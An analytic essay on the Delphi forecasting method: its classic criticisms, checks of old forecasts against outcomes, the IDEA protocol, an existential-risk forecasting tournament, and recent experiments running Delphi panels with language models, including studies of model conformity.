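The best-known attack on Delphi came from RAND itself. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. He charged that nobody had properly tested Delphi's reliability, that facilitators defined experts loosely, that group suggestion was mistaken for consensus, and that hardly anyone checked results against outside criteria. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had established it experimentally. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

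Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. But O'Brien recounts that Helmer admitted Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and listed questions for further research. Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi* (1975), argued that the method's value lay in making participants think about complex issues and challenge their assumptions, not in producing highly reliable data. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?* (1975), agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but objected to equating the method with its applications.

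Coates and Sackman disagreed less than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Sackman allowed that Delphi might be useful as an informal aid to thinking. Defending Delphi on those grounds doesn't help a client who needs a dependable number. Goldschmidt's point is fair, but a well-run study also needs evidence that another panel would agree with its result.

### Which charges later work has answered

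Sackman found no study that had repeated a Delphi later with an independent panel, but he discussed a study by McLoughlin (1969) in which two groups of experts forecast the dates of the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Joseph Martino, an advocate of Delphi, called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it meant a range of 14 years around forecasts for the next 20 years. His criticism was somewhat harsh, because the difference between two medians contains the errors of both. If the groups were equally reliable, each median had a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, which gives a range of 10 years.

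Dalkey's reliability coefficients were usually between 0.4 and 0.6, which he also considered marginal for a useful questionnaire. He added that a test can't correlate better with an outside criterion than with itself. But in standard test theory, the maximum correlation is the square root of the reliability, so a coefficient of 0.5 would allow a correlation of about 0.7 with the truth.

Duffield's and Shekelle's studies have since answered the criticism that the method's reliability was untested, for some medical and nursing questions. They don't establish that a single panel on a new subject is reliable, and the two groups in Murray's study show how badly relying on one could go wrong.

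The criticism about experts has held up better. Sackman cited a magazine report about a Delphi on safe exposure to asbestos, in which all but one member of the health panel had worked for the asbestos industry or received its support. A second panel drawn from the same group would probably have agreed with the first. Shekelle sampled panelists from the nominees of specialty societies, which shows that researchers can choose experts more openly, but few Delphi facilitators do this.

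Sackman also pointed to studies in which lay people answered much as experts did. Bedford found few differences between 26 experts and 25 housewives on the future of communications in the home. O'Brien reports that Welty repeated a study of technology's effect on American values, replacing its 58 senior scientists and administrators with 192 engineering students and later with 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. These results count against Sackman's first charge, because agreement between such different panels is evidence of reliability. They are weaker evidence against the value of expertise, since nobody has obvious authority on values and small panels can easily miss real differences.

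Sackman compared Delphi to an experiment by Muzafer Sherif to explain how suggestion could pass for consensus. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to move, and estimated how far it had gone. Their estimates differed when they were alone and converged after a few sessions together. The experiments with false feedback support Sackman's suspicion, but suggestion can't easily account for Dalkey's finding that medians moved toward the truth more often than away from it. Suggestion therefore explains some of the convergence, but nobody can tell how much from one panel's record.

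The complaint about outside criteria is the hardest to answer by comparing panels, because two panels can agree on the date of an invention and both be wrong, which will become clear only once the date has passed. Sackman dismissed almanac questions as a guide to long-range forecasting. He also objected that Martino's planned check of old forecasts relied on pooled opinion to decide what had happened.

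## Delphi forecasts compared with what happened

Sackman complained that hardly anyone checks Delphi results against outside criteria. Researchers can now check many old forecasts against what happened, because the forecast dates have passed. The long-range study that made the method popular is the obvious place to begin.

### Gordon and Helmer's forecasts

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer set up panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for or advised RAND. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

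The science panel first listed breakthroughs that it considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The facilitators reduced these to 49 items and asked how likely each one was to happen in each of several periods. From the replies they calculated the year by which each panelist thought the item had an even chance of having happened. They found reasonable agreement on ten items immediately and pursued 17 of the others, rewording some. Across the study, they dropped some questions because the answers differed widely and the subject seemed unimportant.

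On the questions about dates that the panels answered more than once, the final interquartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the first. On average, it still spanned about as many years as the panel expected to pass before the event. For an event forecast for 2000, the middle half of the estimates typically ran from 1988 to 2024, so a later reader who counts any date in that range as a success is allowing a 36-year window.

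Some of the forecasts are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Median (middle half of estimates) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | The satellite organisation Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Controlled nuclear fusion as a source of power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station existed by 2000 |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | Nobody had achieved it by 2000 |
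| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Vaccines still protected only against particular diseases |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |

Gordon and Helmer also combined the panels' medians into a description of the world in 1984. Organ transplants would be common, which was roughly right for kidneys. The Moon would have a permanent base, and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. The space panel had agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The United States cut its space budget instead. The panelists had all relied on the same plan, so their agreement did not indicate whether the plan might change.

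Unusually, the population forecast can be compared with a simple extrapolation. At 2% growth a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, the world would have had about 6.4 billion people in 2000. That is an error of about 0.3 billion, compared with the panel's error of a billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel expected much less growth than past trends suggested. They wondered whether its forecast would have stayed so optimistic if they had examined the reasons for another round or two.

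The population curves from the panel's first and final answers did not differ significantly. The panel's membership changed a good deal between the two, so the comparison is a poor test of feedback's effect, but the later rounds evidently did not correct the forecast.

The war panel ended with a median probability of 20% for another major war within 25 years. No such war occurred, which is consistent with a forecast of 20%, but also with one of 2% or 50%. Checking whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time requires many such forecasts.

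Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They conceded that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. For instance, the science panel's median date for chemical control of heredity was 1993 in the first round and 2000 in the last, by which time the question was about correcting some hereditary defects. Doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy in 1990, and European regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012. The later rounds increased the forecast's error from 3 years to 10 if it is checked against the 1990 trial, but reduced it from 19 years to 12 if it is checked against the 2012 approval.

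Changes in a question's wording also make the forecasts harder to interpret. The median date for personality-control drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, but the facilitators had rewritten the question along the way. The final version asked about drugs in wide and accepted use for producing specific changes in personality. Some panelists may have changed their answers because the question had changed.

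### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has run similar exercises on a much larger scale about every five years since 1971. The surveys ask experts in two rounds when particular advances will happen over the next 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions*, reports that panels working on the ninth survey reviewed the 4,320 topics from the first five and rated each as fully, partially or not realised. About 70% had been realised at least in part.

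The share that had fully come true was much smaller, especially in the later surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation, published the ratings, which were given about 20 years after each survey, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
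| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The first and fifth surveys have similar totals, 64% and 68%, but the share of topics that had fully come about was nearly three times as large in the first. The surveys covered different kinds of topics, so the experts had not necessarily become worse at forecasting. The experts expected about 24% of the first survey's topics to come about fairly soon, compared with under 2% of the fifth survey's. The Institute for Future Engineering also points out that later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and which assessors often rate as partially realised.

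"Partially realised" includes topics with several parts, only some of which have happened, and topics that have come about from some points of view but not others. Yokoo's list of advances that arrived more than five years early includes thirteen topics from the fifth survey, all only partially realised. One is the discovery of how thought relates to the activity of neurons, which the experts had forecast for 2018 and the assessors considered partially realised by the end of 2009. A strict assessor could reasonably have considered it partially realised in 1992, or not yet partially realised in 2009.

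A more basic problem is that the assessors did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came about. A topic forecast for 1980 that happened in 2005 therefore counts as a success, and one forecast for 2018 counts as a failure if it had not happened by 2009. The 70% figure measures how many topics proved feasible and wanted, which depends as much on the people who chose the topics as on the panelists who dated them.

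Some individual topics have usable dates. In the second survey, the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The third survey gave 1999 or 2003, depending on the field the question appeared under, the fourth 2002 or 2005, and the fifth 2007 or 2011. In the ninth, nearly two decades after the fifth, the experts expected the necessary drug by 2023. For more than 30 years, successive surveys placed the breakthrough roughly 13 to 21 years ahead. Commissioning a second survey to check the first would have given a client false reassurance, because the two would have agreed and both been wrong.

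Panels also missed breakthroughs that came early. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. Researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the survey. Dolly was probably already alive when the experts answered. Yokoo regards this as a typical weakness of a method that reports the median, since a few experts may have known better, which the published median can't show.

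NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), a summary of the ninth survey by the government institute that runs the series, reports high rates of realisation in medicine and the environment and low rates in transport and energy. In the life sciences, experts in the fifth survey expected 46 topics to be realised after 2010, but assessors found that 29 of them had been at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were realised early. Large engineering projects depend on funding and political decisions as well as knowledge, and a panel of engineers has no special insight into funding or politics.

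A forecast can also be right about a need and wrong about the technology that will meet it. The fifth survey forecast that ISDN, a digital telephone network, would connect almost every country by 2004. The assessors rated this as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. The forecast was useful as a prediction of cheap worldwide data links, which the internet provided, but it was a poor guide to investing in ISDN equipment.

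A newer assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), formally gathered evidence for each rating. It covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, along with topics from the fifth that had not been realised by 2009. The assessors first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts. Specialists made the final decisions. The share of topics rated as fully or partly realised was again about 70%.

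Searching for evidence first makes the ratings easier to defend. But evidence that something exists is usually easier to find than evidence that it doesn't, so the search may favour "partially realised" over "not realised". The assessment also has no comparison group, such as topics the panels considered and rejected, or dates from a simple trend projection. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, draw the suitably modest conclusion that the surveys are useful for indicating the direction of technology in the distant future.

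### Smaller checks

Ono and Wedemeyer (1994), in *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, checked the forecasts from a 16-year-old Delphi study on communications in Hawaii. They asked 25 experts to assess 24 trends and 17 events as of 1991, and compared the answers with the forecasts. The forecast trends correlated significantly with the experts' assessments, and about half of the events that the experts could evaluate had turned out as forecast.

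The correlation shows that the panel had some idea which trends would be stronger than others, but it could be high even if every forecast was far too large. The result for events is harder to interpret, because being right about half the time is no better than tossing a coin if the panel only had to say whether each event would happen, but a good score if it had to choose the right period from several. Experts also supplied the outcomes, so some apparent successes may reflect a view of the field that both groups shared. Sackman had raised this objection to Martino's planned check.

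In 1987, Parente asked 50 licensed professionals whether and when 31 developments would occur in the treatment of people with memory and thinking problems. Finley and Parente (2019) checked these forecasts in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*. They looked for the outcomes in national statistics and asked 12 practitioners when the remaining developments had happened. In roughly 80% of cases, the panel was right about whether a development would occur. Its dates were accurate to within one to five years.

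The panel's mistakes were mostly false positives, developments it expected that never happened. This makes its 80% accuracy less impressive than it sounds. If 25 of the 31 developments occurred, for example, someone who predicted all 31 would be right 81% of the time without knowing anything about the field. It is more useful to compare the panel's accuracy with that person's, and with the accuracy of the median of the panel's first answers.

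Fye and colleagues (2013) found the same division between "whether" and "when" in a broader study of technology forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. If this holds for Delphi panels, a client should trust a panel's list of likely developments more than its dates, even though convergence is easiest to see in the dates.

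Sales forecasts avoid the problem of vague items because a company knows exactly what it sold. Basu and Schroeder (1977), in *Incorporating Judgments in Sales Forecasts*, describe a Delphi at the American Hoist and Derrick Company that forecast 1975 sales with an error of less than 1%. The company's forecast errors in the previous ten years had been significantly larger. But this was the method's first year in use, and one accurate forecast can be luck. Companies also tend to try a new method after bad forecasts, so the next year's forecast might have been better anyway. A fair test would have run the old method alongside the Delphi for several years.

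### Why a record of successes is not enough

Researchers can only check the forecasts they can find. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that few professional futurists go back to their old work because clients often own the forecasts and keep them private, conditions change, and the client has acted on the forecast or ignored it long before anyone knows the outcome. Consultants who do look back have an obvious reason to publish their successes. Japan's surveys are valuable partly because the government published every topic beforehand, including those whose forecasts later failed.

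A published forecast may also affect the outcome. One of Gordon and Helmer's panelists objected that some of the forecasts might make themselves true or false, and Gordon and Helmer replied with algebra. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. A forecaster can still give a consistent answer by finding a value of *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose an event has a 20% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast add five percentage points to that chance. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, and a forecast of 40% produces a probability of 40%.

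This answers the charge that such forecasts are circular, but it makes them harder to score. In the example, events like this one would happen 40% of the time, so the panel would look perfectly calibrated even though half of that probability came from its own announcement. The same could happen when a ministry funds the technologies its experts called likely, or when sales staff work toward the company's forecast.

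None of these checks reports how accurate the panel's first answers were, so they lack the comparison that matters most for judging feedback. If the first median was already right about 80% of the developments in Parente's study, the later rounds did not improve that score. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compare the rounds of Japan's tenth survey and find that repeating the questions narrowed the range of opinions, especially about timing. Since they have the answers from before and after the repetition, someone could eventually score both sets against events.

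### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues used in their study of cyberattacks, makes this comparison possible from the start. Experts answer twice and the facilitator keeps both answers. The protocol has four steps:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. For a probability, this means a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For a quantity, experts also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range.
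- **Discuss.** The experts see everyone's estimates without names. With a facilitator's help, they compare reasons and evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
- **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by taking their plain average.

Experts give their limits before their best guess so that they consider how they could be wrong in either direction before settling on a number. The protocol differs from a strict Delphi mainly in the second step, where the experts talk to each other directly. It also stops after two rounds, whether or not they agree.

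Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the protocol on questions about world politics from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Such forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. The study's forecasts tended to be more accurate after discussion. But second answers to questions about current events can also improve because more news has come out in the meantime.

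Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) then applied the protocol to the Great Barrier Reef, in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which estimated 14 quantities that nobody could yet know. The groups' pooled estimates almost always did better than individuals' estimates, and revision after discussion improved both. The improvement in the pooled estimates matters more because individuals can improve merely by moving toward their group's average.

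The fourteen questions provide less evidence than fourteen independent ones would, because they all concern one reef and a single hot summer or cyclone could affect several of the answers. Part of the benefit of discussion before the final estimate came from clarifying ambiguous wording, and careful testing of the questions might achieve some of that without any exchange of opinions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

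Unlike the IDEA studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants a special reason to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They estimated the chances of human extinction and lesser catastrophes, along with many shorter-term developments.

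Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of other teams. The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive written rationales. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so they also rewarded participants for predicting other groups' answers.

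After months of argument, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risks of AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Discussion does not always bring forecasts closer together, even when people see each other's reasons and have money at stake.

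The tournament differed greatly from a strict Delphi. Participants argued directly with each other rather than through a facilitator, and they knew whether the other side were experts or superforecasters. Some may have defended their team's position because they saw it as their own. A Delphi that fed back only an anonymous median might have produced more agreement, but the median would have hidden a disagreement that remained after four months of argument.

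In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored 38 of the shorter-term questions whose outcomes were known in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025.

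The experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but their Brier scores differed little, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. A scoring rule that penalises very low probabilities more heavily would have favoured the experts more clearly on this question. Even so, the institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long-term risks, so the scores give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction by 2100.

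## Delphi panels made of language models

Researchers can rerun a panel of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and change only the feedback, the evidence or the panelists, because they can start every panelist afresh. A facilitator can't do this with a human panel, whose members remember the first run. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz repeated Murray's study of cyberattacks with one model in about five minutes, for $1.69. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

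These experiments show how language models revise their answers. People may revise theirs differently, so a result from a model panel is at most a reason to look for the same effect in a human panel.

### Five personas, one model

Lorenz and Fritz built panels of five, with one language model playing every panelist. The instructions gave each panelist a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The panels followed the usual Delphi procedure, with a model as facilitator and one revision after the feedback.

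The study's strongest results come from a simpler test without feedback. The panelists predicted how often various AI systems had succeeded at three sets of cybersecurity tasks, using the other systems' results as a guide. For the two most advanced models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' average predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real success rates. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the task sets, the correlation became negative on two of the three sets, which shows that the models used the briefing. But each panelist answered only once, so these results don't test whether revision helps.

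Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared models with human experts. One comparison repeated a study of how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Feedback reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but reduced the difference between models only to 4.4.

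Each panel contained only one model and received only its own summary, so the feedback could not bring the models' answers closer together. Murray's two human groups showed much the same pattern. The gap between models was twice as large as the gap between personas before feedback and nearly nine times as large afterwards. A client who ran only one of these panels and took its final spread as a margin of error would miss most of the uncertainty.

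Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and disagreement between the underlying models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Panelists answer the first round before seeing each other's answers, and different models may make different mistakes. In one case, a GPT-5.1 panel and an Opus panel estimated how many criminal groups, from a baseline of 10, would be active if the groups had the most capable AI in the study. Both panels mentioned much the same limits, such as law enforcement, but the GPT-5.1 panel's final median was 27 and the Opus panel's was 175, a disagreement that neither result would have revealed by itself.

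Personas provide little variety, even before feedback. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel started at 0.73 for the human experts, 0.49 for the Opus personas and 0.10 for the GPT-5.1 personas. After feedback, it fell to 0.55, 0.19 and 0.08. In the repeat of Murray's study, replacing the five specialists with five identical expert forecasters changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Using several models would probably make a panel more varied than writing more personas would.

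### An outlier gives way

In the ransomware study, a panelist also abandoned a correct answer. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The researchers wanted to know how AI would change the $550,000 figure, but the wording was ambiguous. In both panels, four of the five panelists started from about $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Only one persona, a defensive security specialist, started from $550,000.

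In the Opus panel, the specialist's first estimate for the least capable AI was $575,000, while the other four were between $170,000 and $180,000. The summary described one expert's estimate as notably higher, and the specialist then cut it to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the specialist kept the higher figure and suggested that some of the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

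The two specialists may have reacted differently because they read different rationales. At least one GPT-5.1 panelist had written out the calculation behind the low figure. The Opus panelists did the calculation in their private reasoning but left it out of their rationales, so their specialist could see that the others disagreed but not why. One case with two different models can't establish this, but it is what one would expect if rationales help protect a correct minority.

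When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. The mistake also shows a weakness in comparing models to check uncertainty. With the original wording, the two panels' first medians were $180,000 and $175,000, so the models agreed almost exactly on the wrong reading. The lone specialist in each first round was a better warning, but feedback made that warning much weaker in the Opus panel.

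### When exchanging forecasts helps

Nobody can check the ransomware estimates against the truth. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known to the researchers, but the questions had appeared after the models finished training. Groups of three models made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again.

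Some groups consisted of three copies of one model, while others combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The members of a group either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69, and a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.22.

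| Models in the group | Information | Log loss before exchange | Log loss after exchange | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%, and the groups of identical models did not improve. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 usual for four tests. The evidence for a difference between mixed and identical groups is a little stronger. When all members had the same information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error if the two sets of results are independent.

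Some of the mixed groups' gain may be arithmetic, since a group's median can shift when models move toward the group's average, even if none of them has learned anything about the question. Schneider and Schramm reported only medians, so their scores can't rule this out.

The researchers had expected exchange to help most when each model held different information. It didn't, but the extra information had not significantly improved the models' first forecasts either. The models therefore had little useful information to share, so the experiment could not properly test whether exchange spreads knowledge.

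Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this more directly with a Delphi-like procedure called InfoDelphi. They gave every panelist the documents most relevant to a question and divided the rest among the panel. The panelists exchanged rationales that cited documents, and any cited document became available to the others. The panelists never saw each other's probabilities or the panel's average, so they could not anchor on those numbers.

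On two sets of 250 and 231 questions, InfoDelphi's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than the strongest competing method's. When every panelist received all the documents from the start, most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared. All the panelists used the same model, so dividing the evidence seems to have supplied the variety that Schneider and Schramm's groups of identical models lacked. This fits the theory that revision helps when panelists have different knowledge to share.

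The last step of InfoDelphi makes the size of the gain harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that the models were too confident that events would happen, so they moved the panel's average toward 30%, turning an average of 70%, for example, into a forecast of 50%. They chose the size of this correction using the first set of questions, which inflates the 13% improvement on that set. They applied the same correction to the second set, so the 18% improvement there is more trustworthy, though some of it may still come from the correction rather than the exchange.

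### What makes models converge

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Final Outcomes*) gave the same five personas the same 40 news cases and varied how the personas exchanged views. In Delphi and two similar methods, the panelists' views went into a common pool after each stage. In another method, brainwriting, each panelist passed ideas to the next. The researchers broke the answers into single claims and measured how far the panelists shared them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

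When the panels used only the basic structure of each method, they began with nearly the same agreement, about 0.36. Agreement rose to an average of 0.63 with pooling and fell to 0.29 with brainwriting. The model, personas and cases were the same, so the form of exchange must have caused most of the difference. Pooling also left the panels with fewer distinct claims. When Jiang and colleagues added the other rules of the Delphi method, the Delphi panels' average agreement over the whole discussion fell from 0.50 to 0.28, below the 0.37 of free discussion. Two model panels both called "Delphi" can therefore behave very differently depending on their instructions. The study did not measure whether the shared claims were true.

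Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested how readily 23 models follow a wrong majority. They asked each model questions on its own, then told it that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers to general multiple-choice questions, 54.8% on difficult science questions and 71.0% on questions that required recalling a fact. Some of these correct answers had been lucky guesses, which the models had good reason to abandon. But among the multiple-choice answers that models had kept when one other model disagreed, they still gave up 14.7% of the general ones and 34.4% of the science ones when four did.

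The wrong majority was slightly more persuasive when it gave a short reason than when it gave only an answer, and less persuasive when it claimed to be certain. One correct dissenter reduced the share of abandoned answers on the general questions from 22.8% to 15.3%.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried to make the models more resistant to the majority. The most effective earlier method, an instruction to reflect, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers to the general questions, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the majority was right. A facilitator who discourages panelists from following a false median may also discourage them from following a good one. Asking models to reason through the question before answering improved both figures on the general questions, but not on the science or recall questions, probably because reasoning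 helps only when a model can work out the answer.

Newer models also follow majorities, at least when the majority's answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled a blank in a sentence and answered each question 100 times. When ten invented participants chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, the model's use of that word rose by 49 percentage points. When the participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the model did not use it more often. The effect was hardly larger with ten participants than with five.

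These sentences often had several acceptable answers, so much of the movement was harmless. The result still suggests that a slightly wrong summary could mislead a model panel more than an absurd summary would. A test with wildly false feedback could therefore make a panel look more independent than it is.

Models' answers also depend on who is in the majority, which gives facilitators a reason to keep panelists anonymous. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label. The figure rose to 16.7% when the majority had the model's own label and fell to 7.6% when it had a different label. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. Asking the models to reason first cut conformity to an unlabelled majority to 6.7% and removed most of the effect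 of the labels.

A model that changes its answer may still retain a trace of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models, which conformed to a majority between 8% and 90% of the time. In the model that conformed least often, the original premise was at least as detectable after the model conformed as in cases where the others had agreed with it. In the model that conformed most often, the trace was very faint. This resembles the worry that human panelists may change their answers without changing their minds, but the evidence is weak because, in two of the models, merely mentioning an alternative weakened the trace about as much as conforming did.

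### Early applications

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as both facilitator and panelists. They ran 12 five-round studies on the future of generative AI. Geopolitics and international collaboration came up in all 12, education in six and privacy in two. The researchers could not tell whether the recurring themes came from their opening questions or from the model's tendencies. They tested whether the procedure could produce ideas repeatedly, but did not assess consensus or compare any forecast with what happened.

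Bertolotti and Mari also proposed the method as a general way for AI systems to reason. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the panelists had no strong or weak personalities. The later experiments on conformity contradict this, since models follow majorities even when personality plays no part.

A different design keeps human experts and adds a model to assist them. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) first tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%) in their results section but on 84% of 32 items in their discussion. They restricted the model to sources that predated each publication, but it may already have learned the published conclusions in training. The model's conclusions also matched those of a new panel of six sleep specialists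 on 19 of 20 items. Unlike the specialists, the model never gave reasons based on experience or practical constraints.

Speed and Metwally then used the hybrid design with panels of six experts on endurance and strength training. The endurance panel reached some form of consensus on 92% of items, but an item with varied ratings could still count as "conditional consensus" if the experts' reasons could be reconciled. Each panel answered only once, and no comparable panel worked without the model. The study therefore didn't test whether a model improves revision, or whether the experts would have agreed just as much without it.

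In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) proposed using panels of language models to judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. They tested the procedure on 100 Metaculus questions with known outcomes, using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in various expert roles. The panelists answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their forecasts fell below 10 percentage points. Panels with more varied answers tended to be wrong more often, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues did not report whether later rounds were more accurate than the first.

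The method for combining the answers gave more weight to panelists whose forecasts changed less between rounds. This works well if the steadiest panelists are also the most accurate, but it gives just as much weight to panelists that ignore good reasons to revise.

They then asked the panel how likely eight doubts about an example safety case were to prove justified. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates are reasonably consistent, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake every time. The variation may also be too large for the proposed use. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component part of the argument would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. If estimates near 100% varied as much between runs, the panel could not reliably distinguish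 99.3% from 95%. Seven components at 95% would give only about 70% confidence in that part of the argument.
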